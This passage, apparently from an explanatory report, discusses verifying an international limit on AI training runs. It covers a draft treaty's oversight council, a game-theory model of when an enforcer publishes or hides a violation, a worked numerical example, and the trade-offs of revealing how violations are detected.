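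| Access to sites | Ongoing inspections and challenge inspections | Managed access if evidence suggests a breach | None announced |
| Who oversees it | A council, initially of the United States and China, with a technical body | A jointly run technical secretariat | Not announced |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make a violation easier to prove, but its governing council might not persuade an undecided state. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to accuse each other. The council could expand, but an undecided state would have no seat at first. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

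### When a convincing accusation does harm

Even a disclosure that everyone believes could weaken the training limit. In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer that discovers a violation keeps it secret only if the violator will not stop and another state would respond to the disclosure by breaking the rule too.

| | B would stop if exposed | B would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Other states unlikely to follow B | Publish | Publish |
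| Other states likely to follow B | Publish | Keep the violation secret |

An example with invented numbers shows why secrecy can help. Suppose that keeping to the limit is worth 5 points to a third state and that a large run of its own is worth 3, plus another 4 in security if B has broken the limit. If A proves that B has broken it, a run is worth 7 and the third state starts one. If A says nothing, the third state will comply as long as it thinks the chance of a hidden breach is below 50 percent, because at 50 percent a run is worth 3 + (0.5 × 4) = 5, the same as complying.

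In the chain of evidence, the ally's confirmation raised the minister's belief from 43 to 69 percent. If her state had enough chips and the same priorities, the same confirmation would also give her government a reason to start its own training run. Carnegie and Carson assume that the enforcer cannot invent a violation, so their model leaves out the minister's doubts about A. When those doubts are included, better evidence makes her more likely to help A but also more likely to copy B.

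Carnegie and Carson tested the model on declassified American records about nuclear programs. They found that US leaders concealed a violation when they thought it was irreversible and that revealing it would lead other states to break the rules. Otherwise, they shared what they knew. This is good evidence that officials feared such a reaction, but weaker evidence that publicity would have caused it. Other states could react sooner in AI, because a state that already has the chips could begin a training run within days, while a nuclear weapons program usually takes years.

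If other states suspect that A hides violations, they will find its silence less reassuring, and some may assume that the limit has already failed. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it discloses, such as an international organization, may help in some conditions. But an organization that depended on A's intelligence would still hear only about the violations A chose to report.

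If A explained how it recognized Orrin's training run, another laboratory could also try to avoid detection by splitting its next run among several companies or countries. A could instead tell a trusted panel how it found the run and publish only the panel's conclusion, but governments outside the panel would then have less to check.

The minister should also be cautious because A chooses whom to accuse. If she hears only about violations by A's rivals, she cannot tell whether A's friends are complying. A could promise to report every suspected breach to an international body, including those by its allies, but she could not tell what it had left out. Reporting an ally at least once would make the promise more believable, although the ally might then share less intelligence with A.
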